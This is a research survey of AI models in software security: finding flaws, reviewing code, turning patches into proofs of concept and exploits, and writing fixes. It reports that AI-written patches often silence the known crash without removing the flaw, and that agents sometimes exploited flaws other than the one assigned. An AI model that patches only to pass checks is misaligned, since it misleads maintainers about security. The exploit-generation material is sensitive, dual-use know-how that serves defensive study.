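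Together, the systems found 54 of 70 known flaws (77%) and patched 43, according to Carney. In the semifinal a year earlier, systems had found 22 of 59 (37%). The seven teams spent $359,000 in total, including $82,000 on language models. *SoK* counts 63 flaws rather than 70, probably because it leaves out five unscored challenges that had no harness.

*SoK* compares these results with those of an ordinary parallel fuzzer to see which flaws were hard. The fuzzer had favourable conditions, running only on harnesses that could reach a flaw, with 16 processor cores for each, for up to six hours and in three separate runs. It found 30 of the 40 flaws in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, for a total of 34 out of 63.

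The systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, 15 of them in delta-scan challenges. Triggering some of these flaws required an input with a strict structure, such as a valid spreadsheet or PDF file, which random mutation almost never produces. Others could be reached only through a compression or encoding step, or through a function that the program calls only indirectly. A language model can read the code that unpacks a file and write a program that packs one correctly. *SoK* credits the models with most of the improvement. FuzzingBrain's results support this, since it did little fuzzing beyond the basics and still found several flaws that the fuzzer missed.

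*SoK* also takes the 15 delta-scan flaws as evidence that systems can use a diff to target a flaw. This is plausible, but the comparison with the fuzzer can't establish it. The fuzzer explored each program from the harness outwards, without a diff to direct it to the changed lines. The systems had both a diff and language models, so their lead can't be attributed to either one alone. A fuzzer that steers towards the changed lines would have been a fairer comparison, and two of the teams built such fuzzers into their systems.

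The organisers also deliberately made some flaws easy to find by fuzzing. AIxCC's *Littoral Bonsai*, a full-scan challenge, contains four flaws in systemd, a set of programs that start and manage Linux computers. The organisers call all four "trivially fuzzable" and wanted to test whether systems could tell apart crashes with similar symptoms and repair the real cause. *SoK* reports the same intention for most of the flaws in two other projects, the network analyser Wireshark and the proxy program Shadowsocks. A flaw that the fuzzer finds easily can't appear among the 22, however well a system does on it.

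| | Delta-scan | Full-scan |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 30 | 33 |
| Flaws in the three projects where most were easy to fuzz by design | 6 | 15 |
| Flaws that a system found and the fuzzer missed | 15 | 7 |
| Flaws that the fuzzer and every system missed | at least 2 | at most 5 |

Nearly half of the full-scan flaws were in those three projects, against a fifth of the delta-scan flaws. This alone would skew the 22 towards delta-scan. It is fairer to compare only the flaws that the fuzzer missed. If the systems all missed exactly two delta-scan flaws, they found 15 of 17 in delta-scan challenges and 7 of 12 in full-scan ones. They still did better with a diff, but the numbers are tiny. Several of the hard full-scan flaws also shared one harness in a PDF library, where one flaw made the program hang, which blocked the search for others.

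A proper test would give the same systems the same flaw twice, once with the diff and once without. No planted flaw in the final appeared in both formats, so the competition results don't show how much the diff helped. It very likely did help, because FuzzingBrain could skip guessing where to look.

### What defeated the systems

Two of the flaws that no system triggered were in the invented curl protocol. In AIxCC's *Very Normal, Everything Is Fine V3*, curl takes some bytes from a server, scrambles them in a series of arithmetic steps and requires the server to send back the result. A real server could calculate each reply on request, but an input file has to contain the right replies before the program starts, so the model must work through every step in advance without error. One team still scored by patching the flaw, even though its system never triggered it.

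The harder version, in AIxCC's *Very Normal, Everything Is Fine V4 + XHTTPwned*, replaces the arithmetic with AES, a standard encryption method, followed by a text encoding called Base64. The key is in the source code. *SoK* attributes the failures to errors the models made while working through the transformations, and suggests that they need tools to check each step. But Python can encrypt a message in a few lines, and most systems already asked their models for Python programs. The difficulty was probably more in working out what input the program required and arranging it all in one file than in the encryption.

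The same challenge contained a second, easy flaw. The new code copied text from a web server's response into a 64-byte buffer, using the length of the text where it should have used the size of the buffer. Three teams scored on this flaw with a PoC. The organisers based the protocol puzzles on capture-the-flag challenges, and a programmer would hardly ever introduce the flaws in those puzzles by accident, so failing on them is weak evidence of how well a system could review real changes.

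Engineering failures also hurt the systems' results. Full disks, unusual build set-ups and faulty checks that rejected valid inputs caused the systems to miss some flaws that the plain fuzzer had found. Each of Wireshark's 47 harnesses took up 455 megabytes. Trail of Bits and Theori, which finished second and third, showed no activity in the later phases of the final. *SoK* estimates that a system reliably applying only basic techniques would have ranked in the top three.

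### Models as reviewers of real changes

The final did not show how well models find flaws that programmers introduced by accident. SecPRBench tests this on much newer models. Yang and colleagues found no significant difference among the top four models, Grok 4.6, GPT-6 sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, which each explained between 74% and 78% of the flaws. Each Opus 5.5 review took an average of 1.4 minutes and cost about $0.44.

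Progress has been fast. With the same agent harness, GPT-6 sol found 58 flaws that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 sol, had missed, and missed four that GPT-5.6 sol had found. The improvement is largest on hard cases. On flaws that almost every model finds, seven of the eight models scored at least 90%. On flaws that only one to three of the other models find, the top four found about half and the other four 19% or less.

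All eight models together found 242 of the 265 flaws, only one more than the top four together, so adding more models soon stops helping. On average, the models found 73.1% of memory errors but only 51.5% of logic errors, where the program does the wrong thing without misusing memory. AIxCC's rule requiring a crash left out many logic errors. Models also did worse when they had to connect code in several places, finding 69.6% of flaws that a reader can explain from one file but 38.5% of those that involve five or more. These comparisons don't control for everything, since some projects have more of the difficult kinds of flaw.

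A nine-line change to curl's code for a file-sharing protocol left the program holding the address of memory that it would later release. Using that address after the release is a serious memory error. All eight models reported a problem in the right file, but four mistook it for a memory leak, which is almost the opposite error because the program never releases the memory, and the three GPT models mistook it for a logic error.

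*From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a reviewer rejects a bad change for the wrong reason. It compared the team's own tool, PRGuard, with CodeRabbit, a commercial AI reviewer, on twelve previously unknown flaws in real projects. Each tool blocked ten of the twelve changes. PRGuard identified the actual flaw and gave evidence for it in all ten, but CodeRabbit did so in only four. In one case, a change let users supply the identifier of a saved run, and older code never checked whether the run belonged to the user's project. A reviewer blocked the change because of an unrelated problem with how a web page displayed secrets, and fixing that problem would have left other people's projects exposed.

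PRGuard had an advantage in this comparison because its makers had used it to find the twelve flaws. On 31 other changes, where both tools blocked about the same number, the gap was smaller: PRGuard running on a DeepSeek model identified 1.38 times as many flaws as CodeRabbit.

### False alarms on harmless changes

SecPRBench includes a repaired version of every flawed change. The grader credits a model with finding a flaw only if its report describes the flaw and the flaw is present, so a model that wrongly reported the flaw in a repaired version would get no credit. The grader therefore never credited a model on a repaired version, but as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, these results do not measure false alarms.

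In about three in four of the repaired versions, the models still reported some problem in a file that had contained the flaw, though some of those reports may describe other real mistakes. Seven of the eight models reported 4% to 31% fewer problems after the repair, so they detected some of the difference.

*Detecting Vulnerability-Inducing Commits via Multi-Stage Reasoning with LLM-Based Agents* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 106 commits that had introduced a flaw and 135 that had fixed one. The models had to answer yes or no to whether each commit introduced a vulnerability. Asked directly, DeepSeek-V3.2 found only 9% of the flawed commits. The paper's own method splits the work among several agents, which summarise the change, list suspicious code and then check each suspicion again. With the same model, this method found 51 of the 106 flawed commits (48%) and raised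 false alarms on 22 of the 135 fixes (16%).

Without the last check, the method found 60 flawed commits and raised 30 false alarms. Skipping the check lets a team catch more flaws, but the team also has to read more false alarms.

In this test, 70% of the alarms were correct, because nearly half of the commits were flawed. Flawed changes are much rarer in ordinary development. If the rate were 2.28%, the share that Kato and colleagues found for project-days, about 23 of every 1,000 changes would be flawed. The method would catch 11 of them and raise about 159 false alarms on the other 977 changes, or roughly 14 for every flaw it caught.

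This is a rough estimate. A project can have many commits in a day, so the share of flawed commits is probably lower than 2.28%, though undiscovered flaws would push it up. Fixes are also an odd stand-in for harmless changes, since they touch sensitive code but often have commit messages describing a repair. The method also stored its past reports, and the researchers periodically used the correct answers to remove false alarms from that store. A reviewer in practice would not have those answers, so the measured rate may be too favourable. However, DeepSeek-V3.2 is well behind the top models on SecPRBench, and a current model might do much better on both counts.

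## Fixes that reveal the flaw they repair

Someone who reads a security fix knows that there was a flaw, unlike a reviewer of ordinary changes. *Patch diffing* means comparing a program before and after a fix to find what the fix repaired. For open-source software, this can be as simple as reading the diff. Makers of closed software usually ship only compiled programs, so the reader has to compare machine code.

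For a while, the fix is often the only public information about a flaw. In *PoCEvolve*, Tran, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) retrieved the fixes for 26,803 entries in the public list of vulnerabilities. For 97.1% of the entries, developers had committed the fix before the entry appeared, with a median gap of 18 days. About 70% of the fixes contained no test files, which might have shown how to trigger the flaw. The sample covers only entries that link to a fix on GitHub, so it provides little evidence about closed-source software.

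### Solving for the missing check

Researchers automated patch diffing long before language models could read code. In 2008, Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues, in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*, started from the observation that programmers often repair a flaw by adding a missing check. The new check shows where the flaw is. It also shows which inputs trigger it, because an input that fails the check in the new program is likely to do damage in the old one. Their method had four steps:

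1. Compare the two compiled programs with an ordinary diffing tool and list the new checks.
2. For each check, write a logical formula for the conditions that an input must meet to reach the check and fail it.
3. Give the formula to a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true.
4. Run the resulting input on the old program and see whether it breaks a safety rule.

In the chat server, the formula would be

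$$\text{length} + 4 > 64,$$

together with whatever a message needs in order to reach the parser. The solver might return a length of 62 or 70. Both fail the new check, but the old program also rejects a 70-byte message, so only the 62-byte message passes step 4.

The second step is the hard one, because a program can reach the same check along many paths. Brumley and colleagues tried three ways of writing the formula. The first was to record the program handling an ordinary input and describe only the path it took, which gave small formulas that the solver usually handled in seconds. The second was to describe every path to the check, which gave much larger formulas. The third was to follow a recorded run part of the way and cover every path from there.

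They tested all three methods on fixes for five Microsoft programs. The single path worked for three programs, the full set of paths for two and the mixture for four. At least one method worked for each program. In the fix for a flaw in how Windows read PNG images, no input on the recorded path could fail the new check and still have a correct checksum. The formula covering every path used up the solver's memory, but the mixture produced an input in 104 seconds. The fastest case, a flaw in Microsoft's web server, took 28 seconds in total, including comparing the two versions of the program.

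The method works only if the fix introduces a new check. If the chat server's maintainers had enlarged the buffer to 68 bytes instead of restoring the "+ 4", they would have removed the flaw without giving the solver a condition to solve. Brumley and colleagues left such fixes out.

Brumley and colleagues also used "exploit" for any input that broke the safety rule, which is closer to a PoC. Errata Security's *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008) objected that a working exploit takes many steps and that they had automated only one of them, in certain cases. The objection is mostly fair, since three of the five inputs at first only crashed a program and a fourth froze the machine. But the fifth read protected files on a web server, which is a forbidden power by any definition. For the three crashes, Brumley and colleagues also report eventually gaining control of the program by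 repeating the attack until the memory layout happened to match.

### Finding the fix in a compiled update

Compiling a program discards its comments and most of the names and types that help a person read it. To compare two compiled versions, an analyst first uses a tool such as Ghidra, a free program from the US National Security Agency, to turn the machine code back into rough source code. A second tool matches the functions in the two versions and lists the ones that differ.

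The list of changed functions is usually too long. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) notes that a Windows update changes many functions besides the ones it fixes, and has a language model sort them using their names and how much each one changed. Brumley and colleagues used a simpler rule and started with the functions that had changed least. In one of their five cases, a flaw that attackers could reach through Internet Explorer, the update changed 21 functions and added 5, and the rule ranked the right check third.

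*Patch2Vuln* (David and Gervais, 2026) measured how often the fix gets lost at this stage. It tested GPT-5.5 on the old and new versions of 20 Ubuntu packages with security updates, without source code or advisories. About 1,400 functions differed in total. A preset pipeline compared the programs, ranked the changed functions and passed the top candidates to the model. In 10 of the 20 cases, the model named a function that the security fix had changed.

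In six of the ten failures, the list of candidates did not include the right function. In a seventh, the software left out that function's decompiled code. The model itself was therefore responsible for only three failures. In the worst case, the two versions of tcpdump, a network tool, were several releases apart, and 496 functions had changed between them. David and Gervais also included five updates without a security fix. The model correctly found no vulnerability in any of them, although two of the five had not changed the program at all.

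### Firefox and Windows

In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's models on both kinds of fix, using source code for Firefox and compiled programs for Windows. They switched off the safeguards that normally stop the public models from helping with attacks. The two strongest models were Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview.

| | Firefox | Windows |
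|---|---|---|
| Targets | 18 flaws in the JavaScript engine | 21 flaws in the kernel, the core of the system |
| Form of the fix | The source diff, without the maintainers' test | Both compiled versions and a list of differences between their functions |
| Other help | The component's name and Mozilla's severity rating | Function names, decompiled code and Microsoft's public advisory |
| Withheld | The advisory, the bug report and the reporter's crashing input | The source code |
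| Flaws with a PoC | Mythos Preview 14, Opus 4.8 11 | Mythos Preview 18, Opus 4.8 15 |
| Flaws with an exploit | Mythos Preview 8, Opus 4.8 2 | Mythos Preview 8, Opus 4.8 0 |

The Firefox fixes shipped in two releases in February and March 2026. Six models each had three trials per flaw, with up to three million tokens (fragments of text) per trial. They had a command line, a text editor, and sanitizer builds of the engine from before and after the fix, but no internet access. A proof of concept counted if it crashed only the build from before the fix. Opus 4.5, an older model, produced one for just 2 flaws.

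Mythos Preview produced its first PoC in about 12 minutes and had 13 within 40 minutes, while the last took roughly three hours. These times come from the fastest successful trial for each flaw, so they apply to someone who works on every fix at once and makes several attempts at each.

One success in three trials can be luck, so Xiao and colleagues ran three of the models 50 more times on every flaw. Mythos Preview triggered seven flaws in all 50 trials, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so for only one. Mythos Preview was far more reliable than Opus 4.8, although the first test had put them fairly close, at 14 flaws to 11.

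Each exploit trial started from the fastest PoC that had already worked. The exploit had to read a secret from a file that JavaScript code cannot normally reach, and it had to succeed only on the old build. Mythos Preview produced its first exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours, including the time for the PoCs. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 produced one each, and the other two models produced none.

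Because of this starting point, we can't infer from eight out of 18 how often a single run would get from the diff to a working exploit. An attacker could split the work in the same way, though, since anyone with both builds can check whether a PoC works. A more serious limit is that the target was the engine's command-line version, not the browser. The browser runs code from web pages in a process with restricted rights, so taking over the engine is usually only the first part of an attack. Ament and colleagues later attacked complete Firefox releases. The sample is also small, and all 18 targets come from one engine.

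The Windows flaws let a user with few rights take full control of the machine. All 21 date from January and February 2026, after every tested model's training data ends. The models worked on a live Windows machine that the researchers had set to crash as soon as a memory error occurred. Mythos Preview caused its first crash after 31 minutes and all 18 of its crashes within six hours, for a total of roughly $2,200.

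The eight full escalations cost $15,700, or just under $2,000 each. In several trials, Opus 4.8 gained the ability to read and write any part of the kernel's memory, but it never turned this into full control. ExploitBench gives credit for this partial progress, which a plain count of exploits leaves out. A second language model reran the Windows exploits and checked that they used the assigned flaw.

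Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as "less likely" or "unlikely" to lead to an exploit. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and built a full escalation from one rated "unlikely". The ratings assume a human attacker, so they may need recalibrating.

Mythos Preview triggered 86% of the flaws on Windows and 78% on Firefox, but this doesn't establish that it hardly needs source code. Only the Windows runs included an advisory naming the type of flaw, and the two sets of flaws were of different kinds. All the runs included the fix, so the study doesn't show how much the fix contributed.

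### The Linux kernel

*Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a larger set of targets. Its system, K-Repro, needs only the identifier of a fix to the Linux kernel. Ordinary software then builds the kernel from the commit before the fix and starts it in a virtual machine. A language model reads the fix and the surrounding code, writes a PoC, runs it and reads the kernel's messages. The model can also pause the kernel with a debugger and inspect its memory, but it has no internet access.

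The 100 flaws came from kernelCTF, a Google programme that pays researchers for attacks on Linux. People had already exploited all of them, so if a model fails, the reason isn't that the flaw was impossible to trigger.

GPT-5.1 Codex Max triggered 56 of the 100 flaws in its first run, at an average of 19 minutes and $4 per flaw. GPT-5.1 Codex, with a lower reasoning setting, triggered 47. Pu and colleagues counted any kernel crash as a success, but they checked the successes from GPT-5.1 Codex Max's first run by hand to confirm that it had triggered the right flaw. The success rate was slightly lower for flaws fixed after the models' training data ends, but the difference was not statistically significant.

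A second run of the stronger model triggered 52 flaws, some of them different from those in the first run. Together the two runs triggered 63. A third attempt at the remaining flaws added one more, and further attempts added none. Some of the misses in any single run are therefore due to chance, but the system never triggered more than a third of the flaws, even after repeated attempts.

Many of the hard cases were *race conditions*, flaws that appear only when two operations overlap in the wrong way. The stronger model triggered 7 of 24 race conditions (29%) but 49 of the other 76 flaws (64%). Those 49 included 13 of the 15 flaws that read or wrote outside a buffer, and 36 of the 60 in which the kernel used or released memory that it had already released. The chat server's flaw is one of the easier buffer flaws, because the model only has to find a length that is too large. To trigger a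 flaw in which the kernel releases memory too early, the model has to find several operations and the right order to run them in.

The best earlier tool for this job was SyzDirect, a fuzzer that steers towards the lines that a fix changed. SyzDirect reported triggering 42 of the 100 flaws in its own test set, with an average time of nearly 12 hours. K-Repro triggered 57 of 85 flaws from the same set and took 17 minutes on average when it succeeded. The totals differ because 15 of the old kernels would no longer build or start, but K-Repro would still be ahead if it had failed on all 15.

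Language models and fuzzers can also work together. *SyzHarness* (2026) describes relying on a model alone as brittle. It has the model write the fixed outline of a PoC from the patch, and a fuzzer then searches for the exact values. Pu and colleagues suggest that such a combination might help with race conditions.

### How much the fix helps

In *CyberBinGym*, Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) ran the comparison that the AI Cyber Challenge and the Firefox and Windows tests lack. They took 100 flaws from 53 open-source projects, compiled the versions before and after each fix, and removed function and variable names. The agents received both compiled programs but no description of the flaw.

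| Model | Flaws with a PoC | Programs exploited | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 88 | 20 | $28 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85 | 6 | $15 |
| Kimi K3 | 64 | 0 | $38 |

In the comparison, GPT-5.6 attempted 20 of the tasks. With only the old program, it produced PoCs for 11 flaws and exploits for 2. With the fixed program as well, it produced PoCs for 18 and exploits for 5, and the average cost fell from about $37 to $31. One of the flaws was in the network software Open vSwitch, where the old version kept using an outdated memory address after a buffer had grown and the new version recalculated it. GPT-5.6 found this difference and exploited the flaw when it had both versions, but it never got to that part of the program when it had only the old one.

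Some of this gain probably comes from being able to check answers. Before submitting an input, an agent with both programs can test whether it crashes only the old one, while an agent with one program may find a real flaw that the fix didn't touch and get no credit for it. Twenty tasks are too few for a precise estimate, although a rise from 11 to 18 is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

An exploit in CyberBinGym does not have to use the repaired flaw. Wijayadi and colleagues had GPT-5.6 read the records of all 26 successful exploits and judge what the fix contributed to each. In 17, the difference between the two programs pointed directly to the flaw the agent exploited. In seven, it only influenced the search. Four of those seven agents decided that the repaired flaw was too weak to be useful and looked for a better one in the same old program. In the last two, the record showed no connection.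 GPT-5.6 had written 20 of the 26 exploits, so it was mostly judging its own work. Still, the labels suggest that the 20% partly measures skill at finding other flaws in old software.

The commit message can matter as much as the code. When Pu and colleagues hid the kernel fixes' commit messages, the stronger model's successes fell from 56 to 39 and the weaker one's from 47 to 36. The stronger model had no net loss on the 13 fixes whose messages didn't mention a triggerable flaw. Its successes fell by the largest percentage on the eight fixes whose messages explained how to trigger the flaw.

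Descriptions made much less difference in CyberBinGym. On 50 tasks, Kimi K3 produced 32 PoCs without a description and 35 with one, while GPT-5.6 went from 45 to 43. GPT-5.6 had little room to improve, and with both programs available it may already have been able to work out most of what the description said. The kernel fixes came with a source diff, so models without the messages can't have lost much information about where the flaw was. They more likely lost hints about how to trigger it.

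### What the diff leaves out

A diff rarely shows how an attacker's input reaches the flawed code or what state the program must be in when it arrives, and models often fail to work these out even after they have found the code.

The clearest example is from David and Gervais. In a fix for Expat, a library that reads XML files, the right function was first on the list, and GPT-5.5 correctly concluded that the old code could miscalculate sizes when the numbers became too large. The test software then ran 41 inputs on both versions, but none made the two versions behave differently. Checks like the one in this fix often matter only for extremely large values, which small test files don't reach.

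GPT-5.6 failed in a similar way in CyberBinGym, on a flaw in how a program read TIFF images. It found a real difference in how the program's two versions handled a fallback format and wrote an input that reached it. But the fix also cleared a temporary buffer. The flaw probably appeared only if leftover bytes in a half-filled buffer ended up in the finished image, and GPT-5.6's input didn't cause that.

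A system can also choose the wrong entry point. Tran and colleagues built a system that writes PoCs for JavaScript libraries from the fix and the library's code. In the library Immer, the flaw affected a function called applyPatches, but the system attacked the library's better-known main function, which looked plausible enough that the system never checked the choice. In another library, its early attempts called internal functions that did not lead to the flaw. The diff did not show which function to call or how to build the input, and the system succeeded only after it switched to the public function and found a way to keep the library from dropping the dangerous part of the input.

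Newer models can fill in many of these gaps. On 190 JavaScript flaws, GPT-4o-mini produced a working PoC for 19.5% when Tran and colleagues gave it the fix and access to the code. Qwen3.7-Plus managed 77.9% with the same setup, and 85.3% when the system revised the prompt after failed attempts. The flaws belong to five common types, and a single well-chosen function call can often trigger one. This may be why the score is so much higher than for the Linux kernel, where the model often has to set up a precise state first. The two studies also used different models, however.

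In the kernel tests, the models could usually reach the code they were aiming for. The stronger model set debugger breakpoints in 29 of its failed runs, and the kernel reached at least one of them every time. Pu and colleagues conclude that reaching the code is usually not the bottleneck. But the model chose the breakpoints itself, so this doesn't prove that it was aiming for the right code.

They also studied 13 publicly explained flaws that the models never triggered in any setting. In three cases the test environment was at fault, for example because the kernel was configured differently. In two, the model couldn't hit the short interval that a race condition required. In the other eight, the model misunderstood the cause of the flaw or understood only part of it.

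One of the eight was a fix to the kernel's firewall. Both the diff and the message mention "sets", a type of object that holds firewall entries, so the models assumed that the kernel was using a set after releasing it and spent their effort trying to trigger that. The published exploit corrupts a different object, a "chain", which neither the diff nor the message mentions.

Another flaw appeared only when the kernel used an encryption routine that queues its work. Most runs read the definitions close to the fix and never opened the encryption code, so they missed this condition. One run searched that code, found the condition and made the kernel use a queueing routine. That run used the stronger model and a simplified prompt, which left out the usual advice to analyse the code carefully before testing.

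## Fixes that are incomplete or bring a flaw back

A published fix shows what the maintainers thought was wrong, but they can be mistaken, and someone can later delete even a correct fix. Both happened with one flaw in OpenSSH, the remote-login program.

### How the OpenSSH flaw came back

OpenSSH's server gives each client 120 seconds to log in by default. When the time runs out, the operating system interrupts the server and runs a routine called a signal handler. The interruption can come while the server is partway through allocating or freeing memory, so the handler must not call anything that does either. In 2006, Mark Dowd reported that OpenSSH's handler broke this rule. The flaw is CVE-2006-5051 in the public list of vulnerabilities.

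According to *regreSSHion* (2024), an advisory from the security company Qualys, OpenSSH 4.4 fixed the flaw by adding a line to sigdie, a function that the handler calls. The line made sigdie end the process immediately without writing to the log. Another attempt to fix the flaw was incorrect and received its own entry, CVE-2008-4109. In October 2020, a change titled "revised log infrastructure for OpenSSH" accidentally removed the line from sigdie. Writing to the log allocates memory on most Linux systems, so the flaw returned, and an attacker without an account could use it to take full control of a server. Qualys found it in 2024, and it is now known as CVE-2024-6387, or "regreSSHion".

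| OpenSSH version | The protective line | Vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| Before 4.4 | Not yet added | Yes, unless patched separately |
| 4.4 up to 8.5 | Present | No |
| 8.5 up to 9.8 | Removed | Yes |
| 9.8 | No longer needed, because the handler does not run the unsafe code | No |

The flaw was gone for fourteen years, and it came back only for people who kept their software up to date. Debian's *CVE-2024-6387* lists an older Debian release with OpenSSH 8.4, which never had the returned flaw, but the next release shipped with the affected version 9.2.

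A reviewer of the 2020 change could have found the problem from the code alone, but only if they knew that sigdie runs inside a signal handler, that a handler can interrupt memory management, and that logging on Linux uses memory management. OpenBSD was not affected because its handler calls a safer logging function.

The project's history showed that the deleted line came from a security fix, and a reviewer who knew that would have asked why it was being removed. A tool could look up the origin of every deleted line, as SZZ does. The line also contained the name DO_LOG_SAFE_IN_SIGHAND, a fairly strong hint about its purpose, but it was one line in a rewrite of the logging code and nobody stopped to read it.

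This flaw would also be awkward to grade because it is a race condition, and on Qualys's test machines the timing worked about once in 10,000 attempts. Running a correct attack once on each build would almost certainly give the same result on both.

The repair was also easy to miss, because OpenSSH's developers published it on 6 June 2024, 25 days before the announcement, inside a large change whose title describes a way to penalise badly behaved clients. Solar Designer (2024), a security researcher, reviewed Qualys's findings and found another, related signal-handling race in OpenSSH 8.7 and 8.8.

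### How often fixes fail

The best estimate of how often security fixes fail comes from a study of 4,080 fixes in 682 open-source projects, covering 3,094 vulnerabilities made public between 2005 and 2016. Researchers looked for vulnerabilities with more than one fix and excluded those whose fixes all arrived within 24 hours, since a programmer may have split the work. They then read a random 50 of the remaining 440. In 26 cases the original fix had left the flaw partly open, and in 17 it had introduced a new error. Four had both problems.

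Across the whole collection, an estimated 7% of security fixes are incomplete and about 5% introduce a new error. Incomplete fixes typically stayed incomplete for half a year, while the errors introduced by harmful fixes lasted about a month. The 7% is based on a sample of 50, so it could easily be off by two points in either direction. It is more likely too low than too high, because the search found only follow-up fixes that explicitly mentioned the earlier fix or the vulnerability's number. The 5% includes ordinary bugs as well as security flaws.

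*Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes in the Linux Kernel* (2025) gives three common causes of incomplete fixes. Developers may be misled by the surface symptoms of a crash, overlook similar code elsewhere, or introduce a new mistake after the fix. Overlooked similar code is the easiest of these to search for automatically, because the fix provides the pattern. An algorithm built on this idea found one new incomplete fix in the kernel and one that had gone unnoticed.

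In *Process-based Indicators of Vulnerability Re-Introducing Code Changes*, Shimmi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) found a much higher rate in a single project, ImageMagick. They took 400 entries for security fixes from two public datasets and used SZZ to find later commits that changed the same lines. They read the messages on those commits and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge whether each later commit repaired a new flaw that the earlier fix had created. After checking the model's answers by hand, they had 81 pairs of commits, each a harmful fix and its correction.

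That would mean one fix in five created a new flaw, compared with one in twenty in the larger collection. Part of the gap comes from the method, since tracing lines finds follow-up fixes that never mention the earlier one. But the 81 pairs probably include some fixes that were merely incomplete. Shimmi and colleagues told the model to answer "no" in such cases, yet their main example looks like one. In May 2018, ImageMagick's developers tried to repair an overflow by making a buffer one entry longer. The buffer could still overflow when an image had few colours, and the final fix came 313 days and six releases later. The old buffer was shorter, so it must have overflowed on the same images, which means the first fix failed to remove the flaw but didn't create it.

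### Attacking the repaired program

Incomplete fixes could be used to build a harder kind of regression-style task. The model receives a program with a fix already applied and has to find an input that still breaks it, which people in security call a *patch bypass*.

Suppose the maintainers of the invented chat server had received the 62-byte message as a PoC and responded by rejecting messages of exactly 62 bytes. The PoC would no longer work, but a 61-byte message would still overflow the buffer. The model would have to notice that the fix blocks only one message length and doesn't enforce the 64-byte limit. If the maintainers had instead missed a second routine, the model would have to send the message by another path.

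A crash in the repaired program may also come from an unrelated flaw. Running the input on three builds usually tells the two apart.

| Original program | After the attempted fix | After the complete fix | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | Crash | No crash | The attempted fix was incomplete |
| No crash | Crash | No crash | The attempted fix introduced a new flaw |
| Crash | Crash | Crash | The input triggers a different flaw, or the "complete" fix is incomplete too |

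Most of the existing evidence comes from tests designed for other purposes. *Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation* (Desai, Shafiuzzaman and colleagues, 2026) describes PAGENT, a system that writes proof-of-concept inputs for a given location in the code. Conventional program analysis first works out how input can reach that location. A language model then writes inputs, and after each failed attempt it gets a report on which code the input reached. With DeepSeek-V3.2, PAGENT triggered about 65% of 203 flaws from CyberGym.

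Desai and colleagues then ran PAGENT's inputs on the patched programs. They report 32 flaws that still triggered, roughly three times as many as for any agent they compared it with. They acknowledge that each could be either an incomplete fix or another flaw, and judging by their logs, other flaws seem more likely. The reports on which code an input reached encouraged the model to explore as much code as possible, including code unrelated to the target. More than half of the 203 tasks also came from a single project, GNU Binutils, so several of the 32 could be the same old flaw in different versions.

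Wang and colleagues, who built CyberGym, got a firmer result when inputs produced by their agents revealed 17 incomplete patches. These make up about 1% of the benchmark's flaws, well below 7%, but the agents were trying to crash the old programs and had no reason to look for ways around the fixes. A model that looked for them would probably find more.

### A bypassed fix in an agent framework

*Beyond the Patch* (Garware, 2026) examines a bypass that involved no crash, in PraisonAI, a framework for building AI agents, which run tools on a language model's instructions. PraisonAI could load a file of tools from the current folder and execute it without permission, so an attacker who controlled the file could run code. The fix for CVE-2026-40287 required the operator to enable this loading first. The developers added the check to two loading routines but missed a third, and the remaining flaw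 became CVE-2026-44334.

Garware planted a harmless file that left a marker when the framework executed it. One test used the route from the original report, and the other used the overlooked routine.

| PraisonAI version | Original route | Overlooked route |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5.139 | File runs | File runs |
| 4.6.31 | Blocked | File runs |
| 4.6.32 | Blocked | Blocked |

Someone who retested version 4.6.31 with the original attack would have concluded that the flaw was gone.

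A program too broken to load any file would appear to be repaired, so Garware also paired each probe with a control in which the operator had switched the feature on and the file was supposed to run. If the file didn't run, Garware recorded the result as inconclusive. In the chat server, the tester should likewise check that a 20-byte message still gets through before accepting that a fix stops the 62-byte message.

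The public record wrongly lists 4.5.139 as the version that fixed the original flaw, but the check first appears in 4.5.140. Some OSS-Fuzz records have similar errors.

This is a single case, and Garware reconstructed a bypass that was already public. No AI model did any searching. The probes called the loading routines directly, without carrying out a full attack from outside. The case still shows that replaying a PoC can make an incomplete fix look complete, and that a fairly small test can avoid this error.

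### Fixes written by AI models

AI models now write many security fixes, and these fixes often stop the known attack without removing the flaw. *SoK*, the study of the AI Cyber Challenge, tested this with two agents, Claude Code (Anthropic's general coding tool) and MultiRetrieval (a simple agent made for security patches). Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ran three times on each of the 63 planted flaws, with a working PoC and the sanitizer's report for each flaw. A patch passed the automatic checks if the program compiled, the PoC no longer worked and the project's tests succeeded. Two people then reviewed every patch that passed.

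| Agent | Flaws with a patch that passed the automatic checks | Of these, flaws with no correct patch |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53 | 20 (38%) |
| MultiRetrieval | 57 | 26 (46%) |

The reviewers found that the agents often dealt with endless loops by limiting the number of repetitions, without fixing the cause. In the networking library Mongoose, the agents repaired the separate source files but missed a combined copy that the build also uses. Another patch stopped a crash in an image library but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. *SoK* also describes patches that added new bugs, including one that made part of the program's encoding code unreachable.

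Models newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is now old, are better at stopping crashes but still have this problem. *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test by Northwestern University researchers on 112 real bugs from 84 projects. Claude Opus 4.7's patches stopped the crash about 90% of the time but passed the tests the maintainers had written for their own fix only about 61% of the time. So about a third of the patches that stopped the crash failed those tests.

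A patch can fail a maintainer's test without being insecure. In one PHP example, a patch stops the crash by rejecting unusual inputs, but it also breaks calls that PHP is supposed to handle. In another case, an agent wrote a correct fix, but the agent's test conflicted with the maintainers' test file, so the benchmark recorded a failure.

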